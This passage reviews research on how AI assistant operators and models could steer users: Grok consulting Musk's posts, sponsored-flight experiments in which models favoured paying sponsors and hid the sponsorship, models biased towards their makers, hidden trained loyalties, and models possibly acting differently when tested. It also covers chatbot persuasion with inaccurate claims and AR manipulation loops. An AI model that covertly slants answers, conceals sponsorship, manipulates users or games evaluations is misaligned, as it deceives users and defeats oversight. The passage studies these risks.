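After xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, users reported that it searched X for Musk's posts before answering a question. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes buying an account two days after the release to test this. He asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, in one word, and on his first attempt it searched for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering.

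xAI gave its explanation within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the prompt to stop this. If the explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to consult its owner. Users who asked for its opinion could still get Musk's.

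More often, the choice of sources depends on a search system. The assistant's maker, or the search company it relies on, can change the ranking at any time for everyone. In a legal blog post about "assistant neutrality", Srinivasan warns that an assistant can omit sources, bury them or favour its maker's own sites. Users can check the links in an answer, but not the pages it left out.

The websites that assistants cite also have some influence. CircleID reports on an index of more than 680 million citations from ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude, in which 15 domains received 68% of citations. The systems cited Reddit about 40% of the time. These second-hand figures exaggerate the concentration in one respect, because Reddit and Wikipedia have enormous numbers of contributors. But a change in Reddit's moderation rules, or a company praising its own products there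 under false names, could affect the answers of five assistants even if their makers did nothing.

### Memory and personalisation

The same instruction can lead an assistant to give people different advice, depending on the information it has about them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to recommend flights. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain sponsoring airlines but left the decision to them, and each request contained hints about the traveller's social position. On average, the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to privileged travellers 64% of the time and to disadvantaged ones 49%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%.

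This shows that a model can use a few hints about a user to adjust how it slants its answers, though one could defend the adjustment as considerate, since a rich traveller will miss the money less. An assistant with a year of someone's conversations has many more hints, and its maker can change how it uses those conversations for all users in one update. Wu and colleagues could invent a traveller's job in a sentence, but an outsider checking for steering based on past conversations would have to invent a year of realistic chats for each of several hundred test accounts.

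### Advertising and commercial deals

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free and Go plans see ads, which are labeled and appear separately from the answer. The rules also bar ads from influencing the answer or appearing near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. By the end of August, ads were available in over 40 countries and were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

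In October, OpenAI explained how it selects ads in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model, called the orchestrator, that infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation and writes search queries for ads. The system then filters and scores the results and holds an auction among the best. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* gives OpenAI's example of someone who asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand. The orchestrator might search for hiking shoes, although the user never connected the two questions. If personalisation is on, it also uses past conversations. Advertisers see neither the conversations nor the queries.

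OpenAI's engineers explained in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes the answers. This separation is the main safeguard, and so far the public has only OpenAI's word for it. Researchers could test it by asking the same questions from accounts that see ads and from accounts on the more expensive plans, which don't. They would need to make sure both accounts used the same model.

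The boundary may also move. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by a business (announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*). A user might ask ChatGPT which mattress to buy, then ask a mattress company's agent, and the two conversations could feel much alike.

Wu and colleagues' experiment shows what could happen if a company put a sponsor's interests into the answer itself. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In another of the experiments, however, Claude failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

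*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, this fell to 1%. This defence takes little effort, but it only helps someone who already suspects a problem. In a different test, the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders and the user described money troubles. Both OpenAI models promoted the lenders in every one of 200 trials.

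The experiments show that such a prompt would often work, though much depends on the model's post-training. They don't suggest that any company has used one, and no company is known to have done so.

### The agent's choice of action

An agent can steer its user by choosing which questions to ask, without giving slanted advice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping agent that asks about whichever feature the sponsored product is best at. The user answers truthfully, and a program that has no information about the sponsor recommends the product that fits those answers. The recommendation can be wrong because the agent never asked about the feature the user cared about most. Similarly, an agent that asked a patient only how soon they wanted an appointment would favour doctors with early openings, even if the patient cared more about cost. The test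 used simulated shoppers, so it can't show how much real ones would lose.

An operator can change what its agent asks or which partners the agent chooses as easily as it can edit a system prompt, and the change affects everyone who delegates that kind of task to the agent. *TourMart* (2026), a paper on travel agents that earn commissions, explains why such steering would be hard to detect. A platform may have an internal rule against mentioning high-commission offers first, but outsiders can't audit the rule, and it can stop working unnoticed when the model's behaviour changes. A company could also steer its customers without knowing it, because the platform mostly measures whether people book, and a trip that suits the traveller counts as a success just as much as one that merely pays a higher commission.

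### Is it hard to steer an assistant secretly?

Steering a popular assistant may be hard to hide, because it has millions of users and some of them look for signs of it. Outsiders spotted the Grok incidents quickly, but each had a giveaway that a careful company could avoid. In February anyone could read the prompt, in May the answers were bizarre, and in the other incident users could see the search for Musk's posts. We also don't know how many other cases there were, because the public knows only about the ones somebody noticed.

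The best evidence on subtler slants comes from *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), which tested whether models are less critical of the companies that made them. Finke and Casper registered their method in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Other models graded how favourable each answer was, on scales from 1 to 5.

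Comparing the raw grades would be misleading, because some models are kinder than others about everything and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted an equation of this form:

grade = average + model + story + judge + prompt + *θ* × (½ or −½) + noise

The first five terms account for the overall average, the model's general tone, how bad the story is, and differences between judges and prompts. The factor is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it isn't, so *θ* measures how much more favourable a company's models are towards that company. It would be 1 if they were entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else.

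| Company | *θ* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. On a five-point scale, xAI's 0.148 equals about 0.6 points and OpenAI's 0.036 about 0.14, differences too small for anyone to detect by reading a single answer. DeepSeek's R1, one of the models tested, had been public since January 2025, but measuring the slant took a study with thousands of graded answers.

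Grok 4.3 gave one of the more favourable answers after it was shown a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's views and asked what the user should do about it. It recommended no changes and said that xAI had detected the problem, though users had found it first.

The companies may not have done this on purpose. Anthropic's published guidelines tell Claude to be quite cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation, and that rule may have had a wider effect than intended. Finke and Casper also suggest that a company might train its models on internal documents that are unusually positive about it, or that a model might start protecting its maker without any such cause. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whichever company they were told had made them, even a fictitious one, which supports the idea that identity alone can matter. But this doesn't seem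 to be the whole explanation, because Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models didn't show the same bias.

Whether a slant is deliberate makes no difference to the user, but it matters to the argument about control, because nobody chose the direction of an accidental slant and nobody can quickly redirect it. A slant could also fall between deliberate and accidental if a company discovered a bias in its own favour and left it in place, and the company might never have to admit that it knew.

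At all four companies whose models showed a significant bias, the newest model was the least biased. This might be real progress, or the newer models might be better at recognising tests and behaving differently during them. Deliberate concealment could be even harder to detect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have hidden loyalties that tests of their outputs don't detect.

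The Grok incidents mainly show that clumsy steering is hard to hide. More ambitious steering is also more likely to produce an answer that somebody screenshots. A modest slant can probably last until someone designs a study to look for it, and one that varies with each user's history could last longer.

Exposure also doesn't always lead to a correction. xAI's users could complain publicly and try another assistant. In China, the censorship rules are public and researchers have measured their likely effects, but the regulator ran a campaign between April and July 2025 that made companies strengthen their filters. Users there can't easily switch to ChatGPT, because China began blocking it in February 2023.

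## How much can an assistant change what people believe?

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade shifts people's political opinions by roughly 2 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. That is a larger shift than political adverts usually produce, but most of it disappears within months. The effect of an assistant that someone uses every day for other things is much less certain, because nearly all the experiments tested one or a few short conversations.

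### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, who chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers prompted each model to argue for a given position, and measured the effect by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

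The average effect was 9.4 points after a conversation of about nine minutes. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word text it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored or interactive messages about controversial issues in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments were larger than earlier ones, so they were better able to detect a difference of three or four points, but Americans may also respond differently.

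### What made the models more persuasive

Bigger models persuaded people more, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI may not have intended or even noticed this increase, since it has many reasons to update a model.

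Hackenburg and colleagues also used post-training to increase persuasiveness. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points on average for the open-source models. It raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so persuasive AI isn't limited to the big companies, though they have the advantage that a billion people already talk to their assistants.

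Personalisation added surprisingly little, an average of 0.4 points and never more than one point. However, the models had only the person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political party. An assistant's memory can hold far more, and this experiment can't show how much difference that would make.

The prompt mattered more. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Prompts based on moral values or sympathetic listening did worse than that basic instruction. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

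Only 81% of those claims were accurate overall, and telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its accurate share from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that a model starts making up claims when it runs out of accurate evidence. The falsehoods don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better.

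The researchers estimated that an operator who combined the most effective settings could shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in conversations with those settings were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. An assistant's operator directly controls the settings that matter most, post-training and the prompt.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

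A ten-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how much a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text about one of ten British policy questions and weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group discussed a non-political subject with ChatGPT.

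The AI moved people by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did. Those groups included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

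| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

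The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This fits the 2025 finding that information is what persuades people, but it also means the AI's lead depends on someone reading several long replies. The debaters could type only during their turn and couldn't paste in prepared text, which probably widened the gap a little.

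In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, five to ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months, but people had already made the first donation. Similarly, an assistant only has to persuade someone for the length of a conversation to get them to buy a product or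 approve a booking.

### Voters before real elections

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Polskie Radio reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These effects were about four times as large as those of video adverts in experiments during the previous two presidential elections.

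The same team ran experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before their 2025 elections. The chatbots shifted supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points. The largest effect was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a local ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most of them had probably thought less about psychedelics than Americans had about Trump, and weaker opinions are easier to change.

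*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. It also reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect in the US lasted a month. As in the British experiments, facts about policy worked better than talk about a candidate's character. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, though they were all instructed to stick to facts.

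### When nobody asks to be persuaded

These experiments resemble a debate more than ordinary use of an assistant. People usually ask an assistant to write an email or answer a question, and any influence on their opinions is a side effect.

Research on this kind of influence began before chatbots. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that search results ranked in favour of one candidate could increase that candidate's support among undecided voters by 20% or more, often without their noticing. That figure measures growth in the number of supporters, so it isn't comparable with a 20-point shift on an opinion scale. Still, the study showed that a company could influence people by changing only the order of the links.

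Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant changed what people wrote, according to 500 independent judges, and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards.

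A later study from the same line of research, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested autocomplete suggestions on several social issues. PsyPost reports that biased suggestions moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Because a five-point scale spans four points, half a point would be about 12 points on a 100-point scale, as large as the effects of a chatbot that argues openly. The suggestions also influenced people more than the same kind of argument in a static text.

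One explanation is that suggestions change how people think while they write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated assistant put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Even a person who rejects a suggestion has spent time thinking about it instead of something else. This shift in attention might matter more than any particular sentence the assistant supplies.

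Chatbots have a similar influence when people use them for a task. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of ChatGPT without telling them about the slant. Participants used it to form opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage (marriage that is harder to dissolve) and to make political decisions. Their answers moved towards the chatbot's slant. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots that framed public spending around particular values changed the budget choices of its 336 participants.

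In all these studies, though, someone had built the slant into the assistant. Whether an ordinary assistant shifts opinions is disputed. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 points towards the model's own political position. But the effect disappeared when the same models responded without steering, and the study was precise enough to rule out even a small effect.

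Two other studies did find an effect. *Hidden Persuaders*, by Potter and colleagues (2024), reported that some neutral voters moved towards Joe Biden after five exchanges with models that leaned towards him. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events changed readers' social and political opinions, though nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade.

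The difference in topics may explain some of the disagreement. Few people have firm views about a historical event they are looking up, so a summary can shape their first impression, but most voters have heard arguments about taxes or immigration many times. On this evidence, a model's accidental political leanings probably have a small effect on familiar issues and a larger one on unfamiliar issues, though deliberate steering is the greater risk.

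Changing someone's mind also isn't necessarily harmful. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations about public policy with deliberative polls, in which a group of citizens reads balanced information and discusses it before answering. 44% of participants said that talking to the chatbot had changed their views, and the changes tended to go in the same direction as in the polls, so participants may simply have become better informed. But unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

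### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

People are poor at detecting this influence. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*) that few people realise an AI is pushing them to think a certain way. In the experiments with debaters, how strongly participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

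Noticing a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it. According to *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiments who recognised the chatbot's bias were affected almost as much as those who didn't. GeekWire reports a more hopeful result from the same experiments, that education about AI could offer some protection.

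Warnings can reduce persuasion if they are specific. In earlier research, telling people that an AI wrote a message didn't reduce its persuasive effect, and the American voters who knew the chatbot would try to change their minds still shifted their views. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a more specific warning. People with a common misconception about economics talked to ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. Some first read a short message saying the model was biased against their political party, which reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

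Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained when a warning explicitly accused the assistant of bias. The warning also made people less willing to accept the answer experts considered correct, so such warnings reduce an assistant's influence without making people better informed. A politician could use the same message to get supporters to ignore an accurate assistant.

### From one conversation to a whole population

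An effect on one person becomes important for society only if it reaches enough people and lasts. A simple estimate is

population shift = share exposed × effect × share that persists.

Here is an invented example. Suppose 30% of adults have one slanted conversation, it moves them by 3 points, and half of that remains a month later. The average opinion in the whole population has then shifted by

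0.30 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.45 points.

Doubling the reach to 60% doubles the result to 0.9 points. A more persuasive chatbot would make less difference than its initial effect suggests if that effect fades faster. In the follow-up to the debaters' experiments, 1.9 of the AI's 12.9 points remained after five to ten months. If 30% of the population had that conversation, the lasting shift would be 0.30 × 1.9 = 0.57 points, slightly more than the 0.45 in the invented example.

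Repetition could make a much larger difference. Suppose each conversation adds another 3 points and the accumulated shift halves every month. If *p* is the share that persists until the next conversation, the effect just before that conversation eventually settles at

3 × (*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …) = 3 × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With monthly conversations, *p* is 0.5 and the effect is 3 points. With weekly conversations, *p* is about 0.84, because only a quarter of a month passes between them, and the effect is about 16 points.

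| Invented case | Share exposed | Lasting effect on those people | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, a month later | 30% | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| One conversation, twice the reach | 60% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One conversation every month | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| One conversation every week | 30% | about 16 | about 4.8 |

The weekly figure is almost certainly too high. With daily conversations, the same formula gives 128 points on a 100-point scale, so the effects can't keep adding up this way. Someone who hears an argument for the tenth time has probably already changed their mind or decided not to. The true effect of repetition lies between that of a single conversation and these totals, a range that includes both negligible and very large influence.

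People's stated opinions can also change without changing their votes. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 on a rating scale still won't vote for them. Only people near the point of indecision will switch. Immediately after the conversations, about one in 25 respondents in the US and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Rand pointed out in the same article that intending to vote a certain way isn't the same as doing so.

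Suppose, again as an invented example, that 30% of American voters had such a conversation, 4% of them switched candidates, and a third of those hadn't switched back by election day. Then 0.30 × 4% × ⅓ = 0.4% of voters would have changed their vote. Each of them takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.8 points. This could decide a very close election, but it is far less than control over what a country believes.

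### Would it work outside an experiment?

Sceptics point out that participants in these studies are paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would voluntarily sustain a long, demanding political discussion with a chatbot. An assistant could influence its users without such a discussion, by slanting its answers to the questions they already ask. But a few sentences in reply to a practical question contain far fewer claims than the conversations that moved people by 13 points. So it would be a mistake to combine the largest laboratory effects with the number of times people use an assistant each week. The autocomplete result is the main evidence that brief, incidental influence can also be strong.

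In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot that defied people's expectations about party positions changed their attitudes at first, but most of the effect didn't last. That is a good reason to worry less about a single conversation, but it is less reassuring about an assistant that can return to the subject the next week. If the influence has to be renewed, whoever controls the assistant has a reason to keep control of it, and everyone else has a chance to recover if the controller loses it.

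People in experiments usually hear only one side, while in an election they also hear from rival campaigns, journalists and friends. If two assistants of equal reach pushed in opposite directions, the average shift in the formula above would be zero. Opposing messages offset each other less if several assistants share a slant or if people use only one assistant, as most do. People would still hear rival messages elsewhere, though perhaps less often if they also relied on an assistant for news.

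Hackenburg and colleagues also argue in the 2026 study that giving both sides equal access to AI wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the companies that build the models could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Cheap AI persuasion could also help small charities and campaigns compete with richer ones, if the companies let them use it.

There is little evidence that AI-generated fake videos and mass-produced propaganda changed the results of elections in 2024, though many people had expected them to. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about the next election. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because the fears were mostly about material that strangers would spread on social media, where voters are used to ignoring things. ChatGPT also had about a quarter as many weekly users at the end of 2024 as it has now.

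Trust could make an assistant more persuasive than the chatbots in these experiments. All the persuaders in the 2026 study, human and AI, were strangers to the people they talked to, and earlier research suggests that political text messages can be unusually effective when they come from a friend. Someone who has relied on an assistant for years may treat it more like a friend, or may have seen it make so many mistakes that they trust it less.

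Some evidence covers repeated use, but only within a single session and not on political topics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer after each judgement. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their judgements became more biased as they went on. People may adopt a bias more easily about ambiguous faces than about subjects they care about.

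We found no study that has measured the effect of years of use on anyone's beliefs. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in spoken conversations, notes that it remains unclear how small shifts might build up over routine conversations. Researchers could learn more from records of real conversations, but the companies that run the chatbots own a large proportion of these, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on people and AI over time. Such records also can't establish cause by themselves. If someone's questions become more conservative over two years, the assistant may have changed their views, or their views may have changed for other reasons. Separating the two would require randomly assigning people to assistants with different slants for years, which would be hard to justify ethically without their informed consent.

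## What do smart glasses and other wearable assistants add?

A spatial assistant can pick up far more about its user's situation than a chatbot, and it can choose when to speak. The most common ones today are the smart glasses that Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica. They have microphones, speakers near the ears, and a camera that points wherever the wearer faces, but most models have no display.

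The data protection authority in Hamburg took apart a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses from 2023. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) lists a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones, two speakers and a touch panel. The wearer says "Hey Meta", asks a question, perhaps about a building across the street, and hears the answer. The glasses work through an app on the wearer's phone. Thuringia's data protection regulator, the TLfDI, explains in *Anfrage zur datenschutzrechtlichen Zulässigkeit von Smart Glasses im Krankenhausdienst* (2026) that the phone can store photos, video and voice messages itself or send them to Meta for AI processing. When Meta does the processing, it can change the answers for every wearer at once, as it can with a chatbot.

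Other devices can show things too. The $800 Meta Ray-Ban Display puts text and images in the wearer's view. The G2 glasses from Even Realities have a small monochrome display but no camera or speakers. Headsets such as Apple's Vision Pro cover the eyes and show live video of the room, so software can add objects to the video or change how real ones look.

### How many people wear them?

EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of smart glasses in 2025, bringing the total since late 2023 to about 9 million, according to UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026). In June 2026, Meta and EssilorLuxottica launched a cheaper line at $299, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and EssilorLuxottica Bet On $299 Smart Glasses* (2026).

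The market for AI glasses is much more concentrated than the one for chatbots. The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped 4.2 million AI glasses in the first half of 2026 and that Meta accounted for 81.3% of them (Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge past four million units in early 2026* (2026)). Meta's share alone adds 81.3² = 6,610 points to the Herfindahl index, more than twice the total for AI assistants. Another firm, Counterpoint, estimates that Meta has a 94% share of glasses without a display, which make up 96% of the market (FutureFive's *Meta dominates AI glasses market as shipments surge 263%* (2026)).

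The two firms disagree about volume, though. Counterpoint estimates that Meta's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 260% higher than in the first half of 2025 and 22% higher than in the second. If shipments for 2025 add up to EssilorLuxottica's figure of 7 million, Meta shipped about 6.4 million pairs in the first half of 2026, but Omdia's figure is 3.4 million. The total since 2023 is therefore between 12 and 15 million pairs, or roughly 1% of the number of people who use ChatGPT every week, and some of those pairs are presumably not in use.

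### The feedback loop

The best-known argument about wearable assistants comes from Louis Rosenberg, who worked on augmented reality (virtual content mixed into a view of the real world) in the early 1990s and is now chief scientist of Unanimous AI. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), he compares a wearable assistant to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heater until the room reaches a target. Rosenberg worries that an assistant could act on its user in the same way. It would observe the user, say or show something to influence them, measure their reaction, adjust its approach and try again.

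Suppose a shoe company has paid for more sales, and someone wearing smart glasses walks into a sports shop. The camera picks up which running shoes they are looking at. Without being asked, the assistant mentions that the sponsor's pair is very comfortable. The wearer picks it up, checks the price and puts it back. The software infers that the price is the problem, so it mentions a discount that ends today. If the wearer buys the shoes, the software can record that discounts work on this person and start with one next time.

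A chatbot can adjust to what a user types, but a wearable device could also respond to reactions people don't mean to reveal, such as where they look or how their voice changes. It can also speak to people as they make a decision. Rosenberg adds that one system could appear as many characters, so that a person thinks they are meeting a new salesperson each time while the software has a record of every earlier attempt to persuade them.

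People may welcome much of this advice. In VentureBeat, Rosenberg imagines an assistant that notices its user has forgotten a coworker's name, whispers it, and suggests asking about the coworker's wife, who recently had surgery. In a January 2026 essay, he calls such an assistant a prosthetic and contrasts it with a tool like a bicycle, which leaves the rider in control. He argues that when a prosthetic can talk, it is hard to tell whether the user, the AI or a paying sponsor is in control.

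Parts of the loop already exist. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes a research prototype that follows a conversation and whispers hints of one to three words without being asked. According to PPC Land, Meta confirmed in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with Meta AI to personalise ads. But the glasses tested in Hamburg normally wait for the wake phrase, and their published parts list includes no eye tracker or pulse sensor. They could still pick up what the wearer says and does.

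No one knows how much the loop would add to an assistant's persuasiveness. The closest measurement comes from the British text experiments, where choosing each reply for its predicted effect added 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. That system predicted the listener's reaction from text alone, so a system that measured the reaction might be more persuasive.

### Annotating a view or altering reality

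Rosenberg distinguishes between annotating what a person sees and altering what they take to be real. An arrow displayed on a lens to show the way to the station is an annotation, because the wearer knows the arrow isn't in the street. A virtual person who seems to be sitting at the next table alters what the wearer takes to be real.

The difference depends on what psychologists call distal attribution, the way the brain assigns a sensation to something out in the world. Someone who pokes soft mud with a walking stick feels the pressure in their hand but perceives the mud as soft, not the stick. The brain can treat virtual objects the same way if they stay in place, respond properly to touch and to other objects, and have synchronized sights and sounds. In Rosenberg's early research, a delay of 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the effect. Picture quality matters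 less, since a dim room seems just as real as a bright one.

In his main example, a customer in a coffeehouse looks away, and the software adds a virtual couple to a nearby table. The customer takes them for real strangers and overhears them chatting about how much they like their new car. The software monitors the customer's eyes and expression, and has the couple talk more about whichever features hold the customer's attention.

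Rosenberg himself says today's smart glasses only annotate. He credits the Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 headset with first bringing convincing mixed reality to consumers, but such headsets are selling badly. Cyprus Mail's *Consumers swap bulky VR headsets for lightweight XR glasses* (2026) reports that shipments of headsets and related display glasses fell 38.7% to 1.9 million in the first half of 2026, and that about a quarter of those were lighter glasses suited to films and games. The feedback loop is therefore the more immediate concern, because it needs only a voice.

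### What have experiments measured?

Rosenberg's paper is an argument and reports no experiment on manipulation. The most relevant test is *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), in which 26 people did everyday tasks while wearing a Vision Pro headset. The researchers wrote the study's apps to behave as if an attacker had taken them over. The apps used four kinds of deception: adding a copy of a real object, adding something new such as an obstacle, making one object look like another, and changing a product's apparent qualities.

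Each deception changed people's behaviour in 85% to 100% of cases. The most successful ones were also the hardest to notice, judging by participants' ratings, and nobody suspected an attack. Many people complied even when they weren't fooled. For example, 88% walked around obstacles they recognised as virtual, and people who realised that a product label was virtual still used it to choose.

Walking around an imaginary obstacle takes almost no effort, so the 88% doesn't show that people would comply when it mattered. The shopping result is more worrying, particularly for one of Rosenberg's proposed remedies, which is to make virtual advertising glow or shimmer so that nobody confuses it with a real object. People in this experiment used information they already knew was virtual. Similarly, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of an assistant that wasn't wearable, reports that people noticed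 the assistant was personalising its arguments and still moved towards its recommendations.

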